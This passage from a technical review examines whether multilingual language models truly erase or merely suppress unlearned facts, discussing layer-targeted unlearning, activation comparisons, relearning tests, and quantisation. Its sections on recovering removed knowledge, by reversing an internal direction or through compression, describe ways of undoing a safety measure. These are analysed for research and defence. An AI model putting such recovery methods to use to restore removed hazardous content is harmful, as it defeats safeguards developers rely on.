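Real unlearning usually updates all layers at once, so a mixture of these effects is likely. Results on individual language pairs already rule out any single effect acting alone. In the Qwen model that had learned the invented authors in all five languages, English unlearning lowered the Turkish score by 49 points and the Chinese score by 8. A Turkish question with a Turkish answer uses neither English stage, so the change must have reached something that Turkish and English share. But if it had removed the facts from a stage common to all five languages, the Chinese score should have fallen as far as the Turkish one.

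### Unlearning in the first or last layers

A more direct test is to restrict unlearning to one layer. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B at either layer 2 or layer 30 of 32. The forget set contained school chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the retain set contained questions about history and law. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of those languages and in three that were not used for unlearning.

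| Question language | Chemistry before | Chemistry, layer 2 | Chemistry, layer 30 | History and law before | History and law, layer 2 | History and law, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 2 | 86 | 84 | 63 | 84 |
| Spanish | 74 | 2 | 74 | 66 | 43 | 66 |
| German | 68 | 0 | 69 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| French | 78 | 0 | 76 | 63 | 10 | 63 |
| Italian | 80 | 2 | 76 | 62 | 0 | 62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning at layer 2 erases the knowledge but ruins the model's other languages, and that layer 30 is too late because earlier layers have already retrieved the answer. The claim that unlearning at layer 2 erases the knowledge is doubtful. The questions have four choices, so a model that had only lost its knowledge of chemistry would score about 25% by guessing. A score of 0 to 2% means that the model had stopped giving usable answers or was avoiding the correct one.

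The failure at layer 30 is also hard to interpret, because the treatment may have been too weak at that depth. A change to the writing stage should at least have affected answers in the three languages of the forget set, but no score in any language moved by more than 4 points.

*KUDA* (2026) reports that updates to early layers damaged a model without removing the targeted knowledge, and that moving the updates deeper did not reliably help. In both studies, the first layers were a poor place to unlearn, as the three-stage account predicts, but their conclusions differ on whether the knowledge disappears.

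### How far the activations move

Xiang and colleagues let unlearning update every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, then measured where the activations had changed. They recorded activations at the last token of each question about the forgotten authors and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

Before unlearning, an English question and its translation had similar activations through most of the layers. The similarity dropped sharply near the end, where the model prepares to write in different languages. Telling the model to answer in English made this drop much smaller. After unlearning, the similarity between translations was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers. Xiang and colleagues also compared activations for the same question before and after unlearning. These were nearly identical for the first two-thirds of the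 layers and then diverged, somewhat earlier for Chinese. They infer that unlearning leaves the retrieval of the fact largely intact and mainly disrupts the step that puts it into words.

Cosine similarity is a blunt instrument for this purpose. Even unrelated questions had highly similar activations, because much of what a layer computes is common to all text. Suppose the part of an activation that encodes the sawdust claim is at right angles to the rest and a tenth as long. Deleting it completely would leave a similarity of:

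$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

A similarity close to 1 is therefore compatible with complete removal. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not show that a model is retrieving a fact, and they call their interpretation suggestive. Measuring only the last token adds uncertainty, because a model may retrieve facts about an author when it processes the name earlier in the question.

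The measurements would have been easier to judge against a retrained reference, meaning a model that had learned about the other 198 authors but never about these two. Such a model would process the questions in much the same way, so its early activations might also be close to those of the fully trained model. If they were, high similarity after unlearning would not show whether the facts had survived.

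The researchers also measured distances, after scaling all activations to the same length. Write $\Delta_i$ for the shift that unlearning causes in question $i$ at some layer. It consists of an average shift $g$, common to all $n$ questions, and a remainder $\varepsilon_i$ specific to the question. The remainders average to zero, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2$$

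For most languages, $g$ had about the same length at every layer, while the remainders grew towards the output. For Chinese, $g$ was unusually long between about layers 8 and 18.

These distances qualify the conclusion that early and middle layers are intact, because a small common shift was present there from the start. They may also reconcile two claims by Xiang and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues propose that unlearning transfers between languages because it disrupts the shared representation, but they read the cosine similarities as a sign that it leaves that representation alone. These claims can both be true if a small shift in the shared stage has large effects in later layers, for example by making the last layers produce a refusal. Unlearning in English could then affect Turkish without deleting anything.

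### Comparison with the original model

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the unlearned model had returned to its original state. They compared three versions of Qwen: the original, the one trained on all the invented authors, and the unlearned one. They plotted the models' activations along the first two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

The unlearned and original models formed separate clusters from the earliest layers, about as far apart as the original and trained models, so unlearning did not return the model to its original state. For English questions, the unlearned and trained models stayed in the same broad cluster, although the individual questions had moved. Results for German, Russian and Turkish were similar. For Chinese, the unlearned and trained models separated by layer 10, and all three models were separate by the last layer.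 Xiang and colleagues take this as support for the view that unlearning reorganises or suppresses the facts without fully removing them.

But the original model is the wrong standard here. It was never trained on information about any of the 200 authors, whereas the unlearned model was supposed to retain information about 198 of them, along with the style of the answers. A model retrained without the two forgotten authors would also be far from the original, despite containing none of the removed facts. The plots show that the unlearned model differs from both of the others, but not that the difference consists of surviving knowledge.

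### Recovery of the removed facts

The best evidence for suppression comes from an experiment in which Xiang and colleagues tried to undo it. They calculated an average internal direction associated with unlearning from questions about other authors, so the calculation never involved the forgotten facts. Reversing this direction inside the unlearned models, without further training, restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The direction calculated from English questions also worked in the other four languages, and one calculated from Chinese questions also worked across languages.

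Guessing cannot explain recovery on this scale. In English, unlearning had lowered Qwen's average score from 93 to 3. Recovering half of that loss would raise the score to about 48, far above the models' scores in languages in which they could barely state the facts.

Refusal may account for part of the higher recovery figure for preference training. That training may have only taught the models to reply "I don't know", and the reversal may have stopped them from replying this way. This would still be suppression, but of a shallow kind that might not occur with other objectives. However, recovery also worked after gradient ascent and NPO, which do not train a model to refuse. The best recovery scores in Gemma were 42% to 81% after gradient ascent, depending on the language, and 51% to 69% after NPO.

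All these percentages are the best results from many settings. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions, and describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover this way. An attacker without the answers could not tune it so well. The comparison with random directions also favours the real direction, because the Qwen experiments tested both with the settings chosen for the real one.

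However, the recovered share is closer to a lower bound on what the model still contains. Apart from lucky guesses, any fact the attack recovers must still have been in the model, and a different method might recover some of the facts it misses. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can use it, but an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot.

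### Removing the directions that languages share

If unlearning by further training mostly suppresses facts, editing the weights might remove them more thoroughly. Lizzo and Heck tested this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) using UNLEARN, a method they introduced in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). UNLEARN trains a small matrix $T$ on the forget set to represent the weight changes that encode the facts, working one layer at a time while the rest of the model stays frozen. It then removes the part of $T$ shared with related knowledge and subtracts the rest from the model's weights $W$.

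To separate the two, Lizzo and Heck use two standard tools of linear algebra, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) identifies as singular value decomposition and Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation. The first finds the main directions in a matrix, and the second makes a set of directions perpendicular to one another. In simplified notation, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the knowledge to keep. Then:

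$$T' = T - QQ^\top T, \qquad W' = W - T'$$

If $T$ had a component of 3 along a direction in $Q$ and a component of 4 perpendicular to it, $T'$ would keep only the component of 4. The developer gives up some of the forgetting to protect the related knowledge.

Lizzo and Heck compared UNLEARN with six other methods on 400 questions from TOFU. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. Usefulness is TOFU's score for general ability, from 0 to 1. The gap is the estimated distance from the retrained reference, converted from p-values as in the earlier comparison of scripts. A gap below about 0.09 passes the test.

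| Method | Usefulness, English | Gap, English | Usefulness, Spanish | Gap, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Preference training | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
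| FLAT (needs no retain set) | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

(The January paper describes the test as a comparison with the original model, which would make an unchanged model the most successful. The October paper by Lizzo and Heck gives the correct standard, the retrained reference.)

UNLEARN was the only method to pass in both languages, and it did so with little damage. Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail to remove facts outside the unlearning language, but five of the other six methods reduced the model's usefulness in Spanish to below 0.1. Their failed tests reflect that damage and do not show that the facts survived. FLAT is the only other method whose results could reasonably mean that the facts survived in Spanish.

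The damage is also surprising because preference training did almost none in Xiang and colleagues' Qwen models. When those models were trained to forget facts in one language, their scores on the facts they were meant to keep fell by at most 3 points in the other languages. The two studies used different models and very different numbers of facts to be forgotten, and Lizzo and Heck may have trained the competing methods too hard.

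To find out why UNLEARN transferred so well, Lizzo and Heck extracted a matrix $T_\ell$ for each language $\ell$ and compared them. Much of their content overlapped. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that all the languages have in common, each matrix splits into a shared part and a remainder:

$$T_\ell = P\,T_\ell + (I-P)\,T_\ell$$

Lizzo and Heck then removed the parts separately. Without the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept most of its usefulness. Without the remainder for one language, it passed only in that language and lost a modest amount of usefulness there, while the other languages were almost unaffected. They infer that the shared part carries the facts and that the remainders add smaller contributions from script, word forms and how the model splits text into tokens.

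The first result fits the prediction for the shared stage, and the second fits the prediction for the stages that read or write one language. Together they suggest that recalling a fact in a given language requires both the shared part and the remainder for that language. However, a part can be necessary for recall without storing the fact. For example, after the remainder for Hindi is removed, the model passes the forgetting test in Hindi but can still state the same facts in English, so the removal has blocked access to facts the model still stores. Removing the shared part could also block access to stored facts, but in all languages at once.

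The experiment also doesn't show that the facts are in the middle layers, because UNLEARN builds a matrix for every layer and a direction can be common to all languages at any depth. Reporting how much of the shared part came from each layer would connect the result to the three-stage account.

A shared part useful for unlearning may exist only in models proficient in the languages involved. UNLEARN failed in Spanish on the first Mistral model, which Lizzo and Heck class as English-only. Even with a Spanish forget set, it narrowed the gap only from 0.30 to 0.21.

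### Suppression and erasure

Written answers cannot settle whether a fact is gone, for a reason that *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) puts in terms of information theory. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $H$ the model's internal activations and $Y$ the text it writes. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much the text reveals about $S$. Since the model computes the text from its activations, the text cannot reveal more than they contain:

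$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H)$$

The limit applies in only one direction, so a low $I(S;Y)$ does not imply a low $I(S;H)$. If inspectors were equally likely to have found sawdust or glass, and the activations always encoded which one they found, $H$ would contain one bit of information about $S$. A last stage that always answered "I don't know" would reduce $I(S;Y)$ to zero but leave that bit in $H$. The paper also derives a lower bound on $I(S;H)$ that depends only on the layers before the last stage. This bound is a strong objection to unlearning methods that change only the last stage, but a weaker one to methods that also update the earlier layers, because those can lower the bound.

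Applying the argument to a single rumour takes care because mutual information is defined only for something that varies, and a model either was trained on the sawdust story or was not. A tester would have to examine many claims together, or train several models on versions of the story with different contaminants and check whether the activations can still be used to identify which version each model was trained on.

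Erasure is also much harder to demonstrate than suppression. One successful recovery proves that a fact remained, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it was erased. Li and colleagues say their preferred treatment, which changes a middle layer, achieves genuine removal because they could no longer decode the answers from intermediate layers. That result rules out only one way of reading the activations. In their October paper, Lizzo and Heck define inaccessibility relative to a stated set of recovery methods and accept that tests cannot certify it. They leave deliberate attempts at recovery to future work, so no one yet knows whether facts removed by UNLEARN would come back as easily as those in Xiang and colleagues' models.

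The size of the forget set may partly determine which of the two occurs. Xiang and colleagues removed 40 facts out of 4,000 and penalized changes to the model's predictions on ten retained examples for each forgotten one. Because the retained facts depend on the same layers as the forgotten ones, a small adjustment near the output is probably the easiest way to satisfy such an objective. Xiang and colleagues used only small forget sets and caution that their conclusions may not apply to larger ones.

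Lizzo and Heck's results show how much the scale of unlearning can matter. Gradient ascent on 1% of the authors barely affected Llama 3's usefulness in English (0.61, compared with 0.62 before) and closed little of the gap to the reference. Gradient ascent on 5% or 10% of the authors reduced usefulness to zero. Changes that large must affect much more than the targeted facts, but they could hide those facts as easily as erase them, since the output of a model that can no longer write sensible text doesn't show what the model still contains.

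How the model learned the facts could also matter. In both studies, it learned about the invented authors in a short final round of training, and those changes may be easier to isolate or reverse than knowledge from the original training. A rumour that appeared thousands of times across unrelated training documents could be tied to many other things the model learned. To repeat the recovery experiment on such a rumour and compare the result with a model retrained without it, researchers would need a model small enough to train twice from scratch.

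## Return of removed claims after further training or compression

Further training or compression can bring back a claim that had disappeared from every test answer. Both are ordinary maintenance, whereas recovering facts by reversing an internal direction takes deliberate effort.

Written answers don't show how easily a removed claim could return. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of the sawdust answer from 70% to 0.1%, while a model never trained on the story would give it a probability of 0.001%. Neither model would be likely to produce the claim in 100 test answers, so the two would look the same. If a later change multiplied the odds of that answer by 500, its probability would rise to 33% in the unlearned model but only to 0.5% in the other.

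### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further and then asks about the removed claim again. The control is a retrained reference that receives the same further training. Write $p_U(t)$ and $p_O(t)$ for how often the unlearned model and the reference give the claim after $t$ training steps. The part of the rise that the new text cannot explain is:

$$\text{return} = \big[p_U(t)-p_U(0)\big] - \big[p_O(t)-p_O(0)\big]$$

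The next table applies this to invented figures for the bakery story, as the number of answers in 100 that contain the sawdust claim.

| Text used for further training | Unlearned model, before and after | Reference, before and after | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chats | 2, 30 | 2, 2 | 28 |
| Reports of sawdust at other bakeries | 2, 30 | 2, 20 | 10 |
| The sawdust story itself | 2, 90 | 2, 88 | 2 |

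In the last row, both models learn the claim from the new text, so the number of steps each model needs is more informative than its final rate. If the unlearned model reaches a given rate in 10 steps and the reference model in 40, the earlier exposure saved 75% of the training. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used this measure on speech models that had learned German and then switched to another language. These models relearned German to 70% accuracy faster than control models that had also switched languages but had never been trained on German. Because both groups had switched, learning an additional language could not alone explain the advantage.

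Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a fact was removed, because a model can still contain the fact and be slow to produce it again. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested networks that had lost some rules of an artificial grammar during fine-tuning. The networks relearned most levels of the grammar faster than an untrained network learned them, but they were slower at the lowest level because the new training first had to undo the suppression. Longer fine-tuning also made relearning slower, so a long unlearning run can look more thorough than it is.

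Few studies include the reference model. *UNO* (2025) included it for image generators, and the results varied by dataset. After the same brief retraining, every unlearned model produced the removed kind of image less often than the reference model on handwritten digits, but more often on faces. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement.

### Football rumours

*OFFSIDE* (2025) is the most direct test of whether misinformation returns. It uses transfer rumours about 80 Premier League footballers to test the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which read images as well as text. Each player has eight images, of which three show periods at different clubs, three are altered copies for testing, one carries a rumour and one carries the corrected facts. Each image comes with 14 question-answer pairs, eight about shared facts, such as the player's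 height and date of birth, and six about details specific to the image, such as a transfer fee.

The researchers first trained the models on the rumours and the facts to keep. They then tested four settings:

- removing everything linked to the rumour image
- removing only the six specific details
- removing everything, then training on the corrected facts
- removing the rumour with text alone and testing with images

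GPT-4o scored how well each answer matched the expected one, so a high score on a rumour means the model repeated the falsehood. The table shows the average scores for the material the model was meant to forget, after unlearning and after the later training on corrected facts.

| Method | 7B, unlearned | 7B, after correction | 3B, unlearned | 3B, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 9.86 | 8.36 | 7.51 | 6.73 |
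| Gradient ascent | 4.97 | 8.49 | 6.66 | 6.60 |
| Gradient difference | 6.56 | 7.87 | 3.75 | 6.08 |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 0.57 | 4.55 | 5.62 | 6.14 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 1.59 | 8.23 | 4.53 | 6.57 |
| NPO | 8.41 | 7.95 | 3.22 | 6.15 |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods truly removed the rumours, and their main example is the rise from 0.57 to 4.55. That example is weak. A score of 0.57 is below the stated minimum of 1, and the 7B model had scored 3.67 before it had learned any of the rumours. More importantly, the forget set in this setting included the eight shared facts, which are true and which the corrected material teaches again. If the later training raised those eight answers to 7.5 and left the six rumour answers at 0.57, the average would be:

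$$\frac{8\times 7.5 + 6\times 0.57}{14} \approx 4.5$$

The observed rise could therefore have occurred without a single rumour returning.

The model trained on "I don't know" gives better evidence. Its average was 8.23, so even if all eight shared answers had scored 10, the other six would have had to average about 5.9. The whole forget set averaged 1.59 before. Some rumour content probably returned, although a corrected answer may also get partial credit for resembling the false one. The size of the return is uncertain because *OFFSIDE* compares these models with one that skipped unlearning, not with a retrained reference. In the 3B model, the results for NPO and for the penalty on changed predictions are almost identical on all 13 measures after correction, which may be a reporting error.

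Repeating the later training on models that had unlearned only the six specific details would have avoided the problem with shared facts and been closer to what a developer would want. However, unlearning only those details proved difficult. In the 3B model, training on "I don't know" lowered the score for those details from 6.40 to 2.85, but no other method brought it below 5.20.

The researchers also argue that most of the forgetting was catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older knowledge when a model trains on something new. They compared the items that each unlearned model had lost with those lost by a model trained on the corrected facts without unlearning first. The overlap was 71% for gradient ascent, 60% for NPO, 58% for the penalty on changed predictions and 48% for gradient difference. But all the compared models seem to have been trained on the corrected facts, which could make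 them lose some of the same items regardless of unlearning.

Scores on the facts to keep support the argument for only some methods. In the 7B model, gradient ascent lowered the score by 4.9 points on the material to forget and by 4.5 on the material to keep, which is consistent with general damage. Training on "I don't know" lowered these scores by 8.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. The penalty on changed predictions was similarly selective, lowering them by 9.3 and 0.6.

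Rumours contained in the images themselves remained after every method, with an average score of 9.8. This differs from the return of a removed claim, because the model can read the false information from the image each time it answers. A retrained reference model would presumably make the same mistake. Unlearning changes what a model has stored, but avoiding these rumours would require the model to disregard information in its input. Using text alone to remove text rumours also worked poorly when the question came with an image, which the researchers take as a sign that the image-processing part of the model stores some of the information.

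### Which further training restores a fact

Interest in this kind of return grew in 2024, when several studies found that further training could restore removed facts even if the training text did not contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these studies. In one, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In the other, by Deeb and Roger, training on subjects such as chemistry restored answers to business questions.

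BLUR, a later benchmark, attributed such results to shared topics, since text on a closer topic seemed to restore more. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained every model for the same number of steps and took its best result, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter. But the score measured similarity to the original model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may reflect a damaged model regaining its usual style.

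Yoon and colleagues then tested whether similar topics or similar sentence forms in further training did more to restore unlearned information. They had Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors and checked whether it could still name an author from the place and date of birth. They trained one group of models further on other questions about the same authors, and another group on name questions about different authors. The second group recovered the names more often with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the missing names, while training on name questions about other authors restored them within a few updates.

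This result is convincing even without a reference, because a model that had never learned the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would not produce it after reading about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. It is also surprising, because the unsuccessful questions contained the missing names. Those questions asked where a named author was born, but the test asked who was born in a given place, so the model again had to use the fact in reverse.

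The explanation that Yoon and colleagues propose is that unlearning suppresses the standard wording more than the name. The probability of a full answer is roughly:

$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{wording})\times p(\text{name}\mid\text{wording})$$

If unlearning cuts the first factor, for the wording, to 0.001 and the second, for the name, to 0.5, the name almost never appears. Later training that raises only the wording factor, to 0.9, brings the product to 0.45. Measurements of the loss on each part of the answer fit this explanation. The explanation implies that a harmless report about inspectors finding mould at a restaurant could do more to restore the sawdust rumour than an article on the history of the Holt company.

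After 50 unlearning steps with forget questions rewritten in varied forms, relearning brought back no names. The varied wording may not be the only reason, because unlearning with the rewritten set also did much less damage to what the model was meant to keep. Word overlap on the retained authors was 0.41 with the rewritten set, compared with only 0.10 with the original.

Sondej and Yang found that removed knowledge is more likely to return when unlearning damages the model's performance on ordinary text. They ran unlearning 50 times on hazardous biology or computer-security knowledge and followed each run with the same further training. In their main tests, they trained on 80% of the facts and asked questions about the other 20%. Unlearning done before the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1% survived, but most of the unlearning done after that point was reversible. They suggest that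 damaging unlearning disrupts general knowledge that many facts depend on, and that training on almost any related text repairs it. This would explain Deeb and Roger's result, since those experiments allowed a 5% rise. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ in other models.

The paper's own method avoids changing what many texts have in common. After relearning, it reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative on biology and 30 times as much on computer security. These ratios are large partly because the alternatives, when limited to the same 0.1% damage, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, even before relearning.

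Other recent results also suggest that removed claims can be kept from returning, at least when the new training text leaves them out. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model unlearned five topics and was then trained again on two of them. On the other three, it answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. A reference model given the same training would show how many of the nine correct answers were guesses. An earlier method designed to resist relearning did worse, as the model's score on removed facts rose from 15% to 58% after further training.

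*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) compares training on one memorised secret with training on ordinary text from the same domain. Training on the secret restored it within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited. The secret showed no sign of returning after fifty steps on ordinary text, when its probability was below 0.3%, compared with below 1.6% in an untrained control. This control is less useful than a retrained reference, because an untrained network also lacks the ordinary knowledge that further training might repair.

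Yoon and colleagues report that refusal training was far easier to reverse than unlearning methods that lower the probability of the answer. This agrees with the 7B results in *OFFSIDE*, where the model trained to answer "I don't know" had the largest rebound.

### Return after compression

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values, which take fewer bits to store. It uses no new text, so a claim that returns afterwards must have been in the model already. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, reported that removed knowledge often returns this way. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected the model's usefulness, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge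 at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. In one case with the novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

The explanation lies in the size of the changes. For a block of parameters $w$ and $N$ bits, a common form of rounding is:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest parameter in the block is 0.8, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. Developers usually keep the changes small during unlearning to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

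Rounding a model's parameters does not fully undo unlearning. When unlearning has changed each parameter by a tenth of a rounding step, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a full step. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a removed claim returns.

As a control, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also compressed the reference model, which was retrained without the news articles. On questions about the articles, 4-bit quantisation lowered the original model's score from 66.5 to 54.3 and raised the reference's from 32.6 to 35.4, so the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 19. An unlearned model that scored 45 both before and after compression would seem unchanged, but its residual access would have risen from 37% to 51%. On the other three measures, compression lowered the reference's score by 0.2 to 5.9 points.

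Several newer methods resist the return of removed content after quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that its method kept memorisation of both the news and the novels low at 4 bits. *KUDA* found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or on questions about hazardous knowledge, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for parameters whose neighbours also suppress the removed content, so that it stays suppressed after rounding. Its gap between retained and removed knowledge was up to 8.0% better than that of SURE, an earlier method with the same purpose.

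The weakness found in 2024 therefore comes from unlearning that makes small, fragile changes, and developers can avoid it. Zhang and colleagues tried to do so by using larger learning rates and updating only the most relevant parts of the model, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings. Both MUSE and the hazardous-knowledge questions are in English, so these studies do not show whether compression restores a claim in some languages before others.

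### Relearning in another language

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training in one language restores a claim that a model unlearned in another. Lizzo and Heck leave all relearning tests to future benchmarks.

The transfer of unlearning gives some indication of what to expect. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the loss on the same claim in languages $s$ and $t$. One small training step on the claim in $s$ changes the loss in $t$ by about:

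$$\Delta\ell_t \approx -\eta\, g_s\cdot g_t$$

Gradient ascent in $s$ produces the same change with the opposite sign. If unlearning transfers well between two languages, a claim relearned in one should therefore also return easily in the other. The approximation also predicts equal transfer in both directions. This held for three language pairs in the Aya model that Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues tested with a penalty on changed predictions. The table gives the probability of the removed answers in one language after unlearning in the other.

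| Pair | In the first, after unlearning in the second | In the second, after unlearning in the first | Expected return between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.12 | 0.13 | Strong |
| French and Farsi | 0.50 | 0.52 | Moderate |
| English and Farsi | 0.56 | 0.59 | Moderate |

English and Russian did not follow the pattern in the same model, and Shao and colleagues caution that the effect in one direction cannot be inferred from the effect in the other. The expectation also depends on the model. By the same reasoning, English training in Qwen should restore Turkish and German claims much more readily than Chinese ones, but in Gemma it might restore all three.

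Skow and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the other routes to a claim were blocked as fully as the one used for unlearning. A claim removed in one language therefore usually remains more accessible through another route, and later training would often be able to build on what remains.

Other findings lead to conflicting predictions about whether a claim restored in one language would return in others. The internal direction that Xiang and colleagues calculated from English questions also worked in the other languages, which suggests that any training that reverses the suppression in English would restore the claim in those languages too. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest a narrower effect, because sentence forms are specific to particular languages. Sondej and Yang's parameter changes also suggest this, because they overlapped more between capitals than between languages. If the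 effect is narrower, training on harmless English sentences of the right form could restore an English claim more easily than training on the same claim in German.

A cross-language test would distinguish the return of a removed claim from new learning better than a single-language test, because facts that a model learns in one language spread poorly to others. If training on the sawdust story in English raised the claim from 5 to 60 in Turkish, new learning would be very unlikely to explain the rise. Giving a retrained reference the same training would show whether it did.

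## Methods for removing a claim in many languages

After a model unlearns a rumour in one language, other routes to it usually remain. Unlearning it in every language the model supports would close more of these routes, but it requires translating the forget set into each language, and the extra training may do more damage to the model. Some researchers have looked for better ways to protect the model while it unlearns in many languages. Others unlearn in a few languages, chosen because the effect spreads to many others, or change only the layers that all languages share. For misinformation, a developer can also train the model on a correction.

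### The cost of covering every language

Skow and colleagues tested unlearning on nine models, each of which had been trained on facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark in six languages. They used SimNPO to unlearn some of the authors in English only, in three languages, or in all six. They then used an AI judge to assess the models' answers about the removed authors in all six languages.

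| Languages in the forget set | Answers that fully disclose the fact | Gibberish answers | Fall in the probability of answers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages led to the least disclosure of removed facts but produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. Damage to retained facts was the same in both cases. It was lower with three languages, but Skow and colleagues picked those sets of languages after seeing the results, which favours them. Most of the increase in gibberish had occurred by the third language. The gibberish rate covers only answers about removed facts, so it doesn't show that the models wrote worse on other subjects. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that covering every language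 increases the damage to retained facts and to the models' writing.

Using fewer languages makes more sense when a model supports a hundred or more, because reliable translations become hard to get. Skow and colleagues checked their machine translations and found that more than half of the question-answer pairs were missing or malformed in 19 languages. Unlearning with a mistranslated forget set lowers the probability of a sentence that nobody would write and may not lower the probability of the real claim.

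Adding languages to the forget set also helps users of other languages. Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts in all but one of their benchmark's languages, then tested the remaining one. Whichever language they left out, the facts were harder to obtain in it than after unlearning in a single language. Lu and Koehn's combined treatment needed only English and the language in which the model learned the claim, but a developer may not know that language for a real rumour.

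### LingTea

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed an early method for unlearning in many languages at once. Their method, LingTea, uses ordinary gradient ascent on the forget set and changes how the model treats the retain set. A common safeguard penalises any change to the original model's predictions on retained text. This works badly in a language the original model barely knows, because the penalty then preserves poor predictions. LingTea therefore mixes the penalty with ordinary training on the text:

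$$\mathcal{L}_R = \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(x;\theta)$$

$\theta_0$ is the original model's parameters, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones, and both terms are averages per token. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the original model gave to the tokens of the text. For a German sentence with $\kappa = 0.6$, 60% of the weight goes to staying close to the original model, while for a Telugu sentence with $\kappa = 0.1$, 90% goes to learning from the sentence itself. The method picks a language at random for each example, so a run over ten languages takes about as long as a run over one.

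Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on XGLM and BLOOM, two families of multilingual models, in versions of up to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they trained the models to unlearn 32 sentences in ten languages. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy at predicting the next token of these sentences fell from 35.8% to 17.8% in English and from 27.2% to 17.0% in four low-resource languages. Its accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. Unlearning the 32 sentences one language at a time lowered accuracy on them further, to 13.8% in English and 9.2% in the low-resource languages, but it requires a separate run for each language.

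These results show that LingTea can suppress chosen sentences, but not that it can remove something the model had learned. Before unlearning, BLOOM predicted the 32 sentences no better than the test sentences (35.8% and 36.6% in English), so it had probably not memorised them. A model retrained without them would presumably also have scored about 36%. In a second test, with 32 facts, the smallest XGLM model still gave eight of the nine English facts it had known before unlearning.

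### LingTea on a newer benchmark

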